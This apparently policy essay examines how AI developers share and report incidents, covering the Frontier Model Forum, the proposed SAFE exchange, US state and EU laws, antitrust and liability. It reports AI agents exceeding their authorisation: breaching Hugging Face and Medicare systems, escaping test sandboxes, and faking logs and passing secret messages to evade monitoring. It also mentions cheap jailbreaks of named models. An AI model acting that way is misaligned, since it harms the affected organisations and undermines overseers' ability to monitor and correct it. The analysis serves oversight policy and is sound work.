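The Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope more explicitly than its small membership. It argues that restricting sharing to a few serious risks lets it bring together the teams who work on those risks and give them information they can use. A vague mandate could send them many reports of little value and still fail to reach the people who need a warning. Few companies build models that pose such risks, so a narrow scope tends to mean a small group. But the Forum calls sharing among its own members a "first step", and has not claimed that six is the right number.

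The strongest reason to expand the Forum is that attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while testers broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If xAI never hears about a jailbreak that the members have blocked, attackers may take it to Grok. Google's result shows that membership does not guarantee strong safeguards, although Google's model was several months older than Anthropic's.

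xAI is the most obvious American absentee. It trains frontier models, and its owner Elon Musk wants rivals to test each other's, so he does not object to cooperation in principle. Whether xAI has ever asked to join is not public. Its parent company, SpaceX, has joined the White House accord, but that accord's six signatories are not the Forum's six members.

Chinese developers might pass the Forum's test of capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company a few months behind the leaders can meet that definition, and the security experts who protested against the controls on Fable 5 put the best Chinese open models only months behind. Politics and law are bigger obstacles. American companies are unsure what export controls allow them to share.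 They also use the Forum to catch companies that copy them, and could hardly discuss this with Chinese competitors, whom they suspect of the copying. Chinese rules also require providers to report unlawful content and misuse of their services to the authorities. These duties do not obviously extend to a rival's secrets, but an American company might not want to rely on that.

Smaller laboratories are more likely to fail the capability test or be unwilling to commit to three years of financial support. Yet they may need warnings more than the large companies do, since they have fewer staff to look for flaws. The Forum could give them finished tools instead of raw reports. It plans to develop resources that are too sensitive to publish and to share them with a wider group. A laboratory could then test its model against a set of known jailbreaks without learning which company had found them.

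The Forum also intends to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Meserole describes the arrangement as a "side agreement", which suggests that a company could sign it without becoming a full member. Newcomers might then avoid the fees and the three-year commitment. Existing members may see that as free riding unless the newcomers contribute useful reports.

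One extra company would add little to the risk of leaks if it were as discreet as the rest. In the invented example used earlier, where each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report, a seventh member raises the chance of a leak from 4.9 to 5.9 per cent, while the report's total value to the other members rises from 10 to 12. Which company joins matters much more. A newcomer with a 10 per cent chance of leaking would raise the overall risk to 14.4 per cent, and the existing members might respond by withholding their most sensitive reports from everyone.

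By early December 2026, the Forum appeared not to have announced any new members or the start of a pilot with non-members. The list that Meserole gave Congress in June had the same six companies. Five of them contributed statements to the launch of the jailbreak scale in November. Meta did not, but that alone doesn't indicate that it has left.

A pilot would be a rare chance to measure how network size affects candour. The Forum could record how many reports each member sent, and how long each member took to send them, in the months before and after a seventh company joined. It could then see whether the original six became more guarded.

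## More than 120 organisations: the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Frontier Model Forum has had six members since 2024. The Open Secure AI Alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in roughly a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the alliance's draft rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. They issued the draft as a request for comments, so anyone could criticise it before the alliance adopted anything.

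Under the draft, members would send confidential accounts of incidents and near misses to the exchange, which would look for common causes and publish advice. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have a duty to report, whereas the Forum's members may share as much or as little as they like. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the exchange as a place for learning, without blame or enforcement, so it is unclear what would happen to a SAFE member that did not report.

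### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would report. They are cases in which an AI system

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

The rules would apply regardless of intent, and a company could not excuse itself by saying that it thought the target was a simulation. They would therefore cover the hacks by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models in Irregular's tests, as well as the October events at Epoch AI. After Trajectory Labs redirected its agents to a copy of Epoch's website, the agents twice returned to the real one, as Neely recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026).

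Other cases from 2026 fit less well. Anthropic's model filed its visa applications through a form open to the public, and anyone could edit the German wiki. In both cases the agents broke a limit their developer had set, but a lawyer could argue that neither involved unauthorised access. Members would also report "certain near misses", and whether such cases count will depend on how widely the final rules define that term.

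Members would have to keep detailed evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, logs, the agent's use of software tools, its credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, any human approvals and a full timeline. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the harness, the software through which a model uses tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works well for events inside a company's own systems, but SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* points out that an agent may act on a web page that later changes or disappears, so investigators also need copies of whatever the agent read.

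### One report from discovery to repair

Suppose an online retailer belongs to SAFE and is testing an agent in an environment supplied by a contractor. A fault lets the agent into a real courier's system, where it copies delivery records, including those of the retailer's customers. The retailer finds out on Monday 1 March 2027, and the deadlines run from then. Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour limit for warning customers, and Axios reported the other deadlines.

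| Deadline | What the retailer does | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| At once (1 March) | Tells the courier and secures the evidence | The retailer and the courier |
| 72 hours (4 March) | Warns customers whose data may have leaked | Those customers too, and anyone they tell |
| Four business days (5 March) | Sends SAFE a confidential report | SAFE's reviewers, who also learn technical details |
| 30 days (31 March) | Publishes a preliminary account, when appropriate | Everyone, in outline |
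| 90 days (30 May) | Gives an update on repairs | SAFE, and the public if the retailer publishes the update |

By the time the confidential report is due, the courier and an unknown number of customers already know about the break-in, and any of them could tell a newspaper. SAFE can keep secret only what the retailer adds, such as the agent's instructions and the reason the test environment failed. If the retailer publishes on time, the break-in becomes public by 31 March under the retailer's own name, so the retailer cannot be anonymous after that.

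The confidential report is still useful to other members because SAFE could warn the contractor's other customers about the fault from 5 March, up to 26 days before the public account, without naming the retailer. The review would probably find the fault, since investigators following the draft would ask whether a supplier had undermined safeguards the member relied on.

The 30-day deadline is the weakest. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft, which makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company expecting a lawsuit could cite the legal constraint to delay publication for a long time. If the agent had only tried the courier's login page and failed, publication might never be appropriate, and the report could stay confidential for good.

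OpenAI had documented the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. Under SAFE's rules, it would have told Services Australia at once instead of on 10 September, reported to the exchange by 18 August, and published by 11 September, 13 days before the prime minister spoke. These deadlines start at discovery, so they would not speed up discovery itself.

The proposed timetable is faster than current practice. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports the results of the security company Manifold's study of 59 public incidents involving agents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, including the time taken to discover the incident. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. SAFE would collect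 this information in confidence, so its reviewers could know much more about an incident than the public does now.

### Analysis and governance

SAFE's reviewers would look for failures that recur across members and turn them into advice others can apply, which could include reusable tests, rules for detecting suspicious behaviour and recommended settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, Virtualization & Cloud Review reports that the draft suggests blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, having someone independent check that the environment is sealed, and stopping the agent automatically when its permission is in doubt. Several of these measures might have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

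Under the draft, the exchange would be governed independently, and no single company or part of the industry would control the findings. Proposed participants include AI developers, businesses that use AI, cloud and testing companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers". If that status lets a regulator read the reports, members' lawyers will treat filing a report as telling the regulator.

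It is also unclear who would hold the reports. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) objects that they would go to the alliance, and that removing the reporter's identity is so far only a principle. Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, which makes the alliance less dependent on one company. But the Foundation was one of the alliance's first partners, so it is not a custodian from outside the industry.

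In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, makes a related objection. Accascina has used the NASA reporting system for pilots that SAFE cites as a model, and stresses that NASA is a public body with no power to punish. SAFE has no such body and no role for international public institutions. Accascina wants these institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without seeing confidential reports, and wants this agreed before a trial phase fixes the incident categories.

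### Who has joined, who has endorsed the draft and who can report

The alliance has more than 120 member organisations. It existed before the SAFE draft and has other aims, chiefly to build open-source security tools. News coverage often uses the membership figure to describe SAFE as a proposal from more than 120 organisations.

| What an organisation has done | What this shows | Who has done it |
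|---|---|---|
| Signed the open letter that led to the alliance | It wants the White House to support open-source AI | More than 200 companies, including OpenAI and Google |
| Joined the alliance | It supports open security tools | More than 120 organisations by 4 August |
| Helped to write the SAFE draft | It supports some form of incident reporting | Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others |
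| Filed a report with SAFE | It is willing to describe its own failures | Apparently nobody |

The software company GitLab joined the alliance in October. Its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), covers its public code and security documents but does not mention SAFE. Red Hat, by contrast, has publicly promoted the SAFE draft, which it helped to write. Members have so far given the alliance mostly software, as NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* shows. A company can advertise its skill by giving away a good tool, but not by reporting a runaway agent.

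Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's other four members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had still not joined the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Nvidia and the French company Mistral, which both train their own models, are members. But six of the seven incidents tabulated earlier involved agents run by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim in one of these six, could have reported it, but without knowing what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

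The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Dario Amodei kept Anthropic out over concern that people could turn open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, into weapons. He was objecting to the alliance's support for open models, not to incident reporting, so the organisers could avoid this objection by letting companies join SAFE without joining the alliance. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, pointed to the "hundreds and hundreds" of companies that the Linux Foundation was still vetting. Those companies would make the exchange larger but may not have the reports it most needs.

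The public comments had produced no visible change by early December. The Open Secure AI Alliance appeared not to have issued a revised draft, and its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had a link for joining but none for filing a report. SAFE seems not to have had a working channel for reports yet.

### More observations and more readers

A broad membership should help SAFE find patterns, because many companies run agents built on similar models and connected to similar systems. To recognise a failure as recurring, its reviewers need at least two reports of it. If each of *n* members independently has a probability *p* of meeting the failure and reporting it within a year, the chance of at least two reports is

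1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

Suppose 2 per cent of members meet a particular fault each year.

| Members | Share of affected members that report | Chance of at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All | 0.6% |
| 120 | All | 69% |
| 120 | One in ten | 2.4% |

The large exchange does far better if its members report, but loses nearly all of its advantage if most of them do not. Who the members are also matters, because frontier developers run far more experiments than most companies. If each of six frontier developers had a 20 per cent chance of encountering the fault, they would produce at least two reports 34 per cent of the time. For faults in frontier models, the four missing developers could help SAFE more than a hundred ordinary members.

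Different kinds of members also see different parts of an incident. In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores gives the example of ROME, an agent that escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, and the training team at first took the alarm for an ordinary security problem. If an agent's operator, cloud provider and target all belonged to SAFE, each could report what it saw, and the operator would find it harder to hide the incident.

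The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who read a report. At the 1 per cent risk per recipient assumed in the earlier example, a report read by reviewers from ten member companies would have about a 10 per cent chance of leaking. Some of those reviewers might work for a security firm that sells protection against such failures, or for a bank deciding which AI model to buy. An exchange with many kinds of member therefore needs stricter limits on who can read which reports than a group of engineers from similar companies.

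### Sharing without a safe harbour

SAFE offers no legal safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and argues that a court could make a company hand over the records it kept for SAFE. The alliance can't fix this alone, because only the law can stop a regulator or a victim from using the evidence. Flores doubts that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after the disclosures of 2026.

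The organisers reply that security professionals already share information. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to take part. This existing habit should help with reports about outside attackers, but it is less reassuring about a company's own mistakes, for which the company may be liable. Soriano also spoke when the draft was new and no company had yet had to file anything. By October Weatherford was more cautious, acknowledging that companies would ask whether such sharing was best for them.

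Nvidia also has a political interest in the project. Weatherford said it was trying to "get in front of" the discussion in Washington about new AI laws. A voluntary exchange could persuade legislators to wait, but they would have reason to ask first how many reports it had received.

### Would planned publication make members more candid?

Neely thinks the prospect of publication makes companies candid. In its account of the October events, Trajectory Labs disclosed an embarrassing gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave, and Neely attributes this frankness to the company knowing that Epoch AI would publish too. But Neely admits that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

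SAFE's rules could create a similar certainty when an incident has a victim. The operator has to tell the victim at once, so it can no longer count on keeping the event quiet, and a frank report on the fourth business day adds little embarrassment. Planned publication probably encourages early candour in these cases, unless the company expects a lawsuit and its lawyers cut the report to the minimum.

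A company can still keep a near miss secret if nobody outside has noticed it, and the possibility of a public report a month later gives it a reason to do so, or to describe the event as too minor to count. Publication is therefore likely to deter candour about near misses, which are the events that SAFE has the best chance of learning about before anyone else. Accascina's rule of "reports confidential, lessons public" suits them better. The drafters could adopt it by promising never to require a public account of an event that affected nobody outside the company, and by publishing only what other members need to check their own systems.

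## Laws that require reporting, protect it or discourage it

SAFE would bind only the companies that chose to join it, while a government can require every developer to report. Only a government can stop courts and regulators from using a report against the company that wrote it. By December 2026, California and the European Union required developers to report serious AI incidents, and New York was about to do the same, but developers still had little legal protection when they described their own failures.

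### Duties to report in California, New York and the EU

California's law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares these laws with the EU's AI Act. The table draws on that comparison, the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and, for New York's revenue threshold, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

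| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property |
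| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | The EU's AI Office |

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), and this leads to death or injury;
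- a "catastrophic risk" does harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply when nobody is hurt and nothing is destroyed. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's bill covered events showing "an increased risk of critical harm", which the sponsor's spokesperson said could include events that had not yet led to harm. The final law uses essentially California's definition, so it excludes most near misses.

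California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the emergency office and the attorney general may pass them to other parts of government. None of the three regimes requires a developer to tell its rivals what it learned. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary could show that a type of failure is common, but it would come too late and with too little detail for a rival to find the same flaw in its own systems.

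### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could have qualified only as deception.

Whether the law covers this incident is less clear than it seems. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring.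 Someone would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how large an increase is material. METR published its findings about two weeks after Snow spoke, so the state may have reached its view without them.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The reporting threshold is so high that the state would hear nothing from companies whether they obeyed the law or ignored it, so it could not judge compliance from an absence of reports.

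OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, since the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A vague duty may have worked better here than California's more precise one, because a company unsure whether it must report has reason to do so when the regulator can fine it.

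A shorter deadline would have made no difference to this case, since OpenAI went public the day after it traced the breach to its own agents. It also would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because reports under SB 53 go to California officials. OpenAI had documented that breach by 12 August and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. If the breach had been reportable, the report to California would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour deadline, or by 27 August under a 15-day deadline.

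Reporting deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of it before any reporting deadline would have started.

California may widen its AI law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Newsom has already signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors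 and create a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The legislature could require those auditors to investigate incidents too.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The document defines two kinds of event.

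- In a **control incident**, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight.
- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a jailbreak does not count. An event can qualify without harming outsiders. The visa applications would therefore count, as would the takeover of OpenAI's internal software server on 5 July, which was only a near miss if judged by harm. An example of a control near miss might be staff finding an open route to the internet before any agent had used it. A blocked attempt to escape is harder to classify, because the agent broke a policy but the control worked.

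The NSA (2026) press release does not keep strictly to the agencies' own wording. It describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on this summary might not report an agent that escaped from its test environment but did nothing else.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that after making any reports the law requires, a company can voluntarily send accounts of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. It advises companies to explain the unsanctioned actions as well as the damage in these accounts, to give victims' responders timelines and transcripts, and to pass lessons to other model developers, testing contractors and infrastructure providers. A warning from Google about Irregular's test environment would have followed this advice.

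NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will set up a "community of interest" to exchange lessons and a separate task group on monitoring and containing agents. The task group is for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so it will presumably be smaller. Engineers could discuss particular failures in the task group and share general lessons with the larger community.

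### The White House process and Singapore's pilot

In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report them to the federal government. Hoefer says these incidents include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which is a wider scope than the three agencies' control incidents.

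No finished process appears to have become public by early December. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events, so for now political pressure is what backs the word "must". Companies will want to know who else in government may read a report and what officials may do with it. In June, news of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 led to export controls, which may make developers hesitate to report future jailbreaks.

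Singapore has proposed that countries exchange information about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small pilot to an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. A wider framework could follow if the pilot worked.

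Wong pointed out that information about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures and near misses. Including these users would make the exchange less dependent on developers' candour. But users can usually describe what a model did, not why, so someone would still need the developer's records. It makes sense to start with a few countries because each has its own rules on secrecy and disclosure. Five countries form 10 pairs that would have to trust each other's rules, while 22 form 231.

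### Competition law and talk between rivals

Sending a report to a rival can raise competition problems that rarely arise when sending it to a government. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses four under US antitrust law: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. The table applies these concerns to exchanges AI developers might make. The ratings are rough judgements, not legal rulings.

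| Exchange between rivals | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or a fault in a shared contractor's test environment | Low | Each company can repair its own systems without learning the other's commercial plans |
| A warning about a customer who copies models | Low to medium | Each company may block the customer, but agreeing to do so together could look like a boycott |
| The training methods behind a failure | Medium | The companies may stop competing to find better methods |
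| Prices, customers or release dates | High | Rivals could use the information to avoid competing |
| An agreement to delay a model | High | It limits what customers can buy, even if the motive is safety |

Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. Until 2024, the two US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines acknowledging that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers. In 2024, Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

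The same agencies had reasoned in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. This reasoning applies easily to information about jailbreaks, but less easily to an account of how a company trained its newest model and what went wrong.

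Competition authorities tend to worry most about exchanges of information in industries with few sellers, because a handful of companies can coordinate more easily than a hundred. The small groups in which engineers find it easiest to be frank are therefore also the most likely to attract suspicion. A custodian can reduce the risk by removing commercial details before passing a report on. Admitting any developer that meets published conditions would help answer the charge that the largest companies are forming a cartel.

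New guidance from the agencies would be the quickest remedy. It could list topics that companies may discuss and ones they must avoid, but unlike an exemption passed by Congress, it would not bind a court hearing a private lawsuit. Felstead suggests modelling legislation on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. One precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law that exempted exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust rules. A similar exemption for AI could cover technical information about safety failures but exclude release dates and agreements to delay products, making it harder for companies to use the exemption to hide collusion.

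### Reports as evidence in court

California's emergency office had not required a report on the Hugging Face breach, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

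California claims that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had published at most a third of the cases it knew about. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta also said the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

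Other developers might respond by publishing more, since the gap between OpenAI's public and private figures has become part of the case against it. Or they might investigate and record less, since nobody can cite an unrecorded incident. The temptation to record less is probably stronger for near misses, which outsiders are unlikely to discover.

The details most useful to engineers can also do the most damage in court. California alleges that an agent escaped during training on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Other developers could learn from an explanation of why the alarm did not stop the run, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same explanation against OpenAI.

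The fines at stake are small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so 80 incidents would total $400,000 if a court counted each as one violation by both. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. Criminal law seems a lesser threat, because the main US computer-crime statute requires intentional access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta note that this requirement is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself.

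The October practices recommend that companies preserve model weights, reasoning records and even the actions that safeguards rejected, all of which could become evidence. National Law Review expects courts to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, even though they are voluntary. It advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings may be legally privileged. But a company can lose that privilege by showing a report to a rival, so this advice works against the agencies' recommendation to share lessons.

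### The protection that cybersecurity reports receive

Companies that report cyberattacks have more protection. A federal programme for information about critical infrastructure can shield voluntary reports from public disclosure (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law behind the programme also restricts how good-faith reports can be used in civil lawsuits. A plaintiff can still prove the same facts with other evidence, so the company can still be held responsible for the event.

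CIRCIA, a law that Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and it bars courts from admitting those reports as evidence. The reporting requirement had not yet taken effect in November 2026 because the detailed rule was still awaiting White House review. A similar scheme for AI developers could take just as long.

These protections suit victims of attacks better than companies whose own agents carried out the attack. OpenAI's system was the source of a cybersecurity incident in which Hugging Face was the victim, and a developer in OpenAI's position could not safely assume that a law written for victims would cover it.

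Even the existing protection for conversations has shrunk. The US Department of Homeland Security dismantled a partnership council in which companies and officials discussed threats to critical infrastructure, and 15 months later replaced it with ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the old council gave participants liability protections that let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure. ANCHOR-CI does not offer those protections. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a sharing centre for the health industry, said that industry leaders had relied on them to speak candidly. Weiss is an interested party, but he was describing people who had already been meeting for years, and AI developers new to such meetings are unlikely to speak more freely than they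 did.

### Should near-miss reports be mandatory?

Zaheed Kara argues for much wider duties in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI in September 2026. Kara wants developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent took a given action, and plan repairs that someone would check. Lessons would go to the whole industry, and governments would test safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

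As described earlier, the Frontier Model Forum objects that such duties would make serious reports harder to spot and companies less open with a sharing group.

The objection about volume seems the weaker of the two. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of internal cases in September. If a government received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 12 full-time reviewers. Picking out the few reports that matter is harder and requires a severity scale, which the three US agencies have left for future work.

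The effect on candour is a better reason for caution, and Wei and Heim's study supports it. A legally required report may not be useful, since a company can meet the deadline with three guarded sentences. SB 53 requires little more than that: the date, a "short and plain statement", the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. But companies can ignore voluntary channels altogether.

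Independent investigation is the hardest part of GovAI's plan to achieve through voluntary arrangements. Mission Local reports that the researchers OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face breach agreed not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and remedied it. A company can always set such terms for researchers it invites, but an investigator with legal powers would not have to accept them.

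### Combining a duty with a safe harbour

A simple calculation shows why the two approaches need each other. Suppose a company has had a near miss and would lose an amount *L* if someone used the facts against it. If it reports, this happens with probability *p*. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the event with probability *q*, and the company then loses *L* and pays a penalty *F* for not reporting. Reporting is cheaper when

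*p* × *L* < *q* × (*L* + *F*).

The table uses invented figures, with a loss of $10 million and a 5 per cent chance that a silent company is found out.

| Chance that a report leads to the loss | Expected cost of reporting | Penalty above which silence costs more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no safe harbour) | $3 million | $50 million |
| 10% (partial safe harbour) | $1 million | $10 million |
| 5% (strong safe harbour) | $0.5 million | Zero |

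Without a safe harbour, only an enormous penalty would give a developer reason to report a near miss it could keep secret, whereas with a strong safe harbour even a small fine is enough. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers.

Raising the chance of discovery also encourages reporting. If that chance were 30 per cent, any penalty would make silence more expensive than reporting, even with no safe harbour. Employees are most likely to know about a hidden near miss, and SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protected recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law may not protect a researcher who took concerns to one.

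A workable compromise would require companies to send a short notice of every serious incident, and of near misses above a defined severity, soon after discovery. They could give the full account later under a safe harbour. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, so it seems reasonable to require only preliminary facts at first. Reporting lesser near misses could stay voluntary, which would address the Forum's concern about volume.

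The duty to report should apply once a company discovers an event, whether or not it has told anyone. Telling rivals would then create no new obligation, and the company could not avoid the duty by keeping quiet. The safe harbour should protect the report itself but let victims sue using other evidence. A company that lied or left out important facts should lose this protection. Legislators may resist even this limited protection after the incidents of 2026, which is a good argument for GovAI's proposal to start with pilots.

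Some of this needs no legislation. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a paper, led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, that proposes a kind of bond. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. This would make free riding expensive in a group of any size. A company that sent no reports because it had no incidents should not lose its deposit, though, so the organiser would need a way to judge good faith, such as occasional audits of members' internal records.

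## Aviation: confidential reports from individuals to a neutral body

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA, has the best-known safe harbour in American safety regulation. It protects individuals, mainly pilots, and not companies. SAFE's organisers cite ASRS as a model. Airlines also pool safety data as companies, in a separate programme with a different custodian, and that programme may be the better guide for AI developers.

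### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

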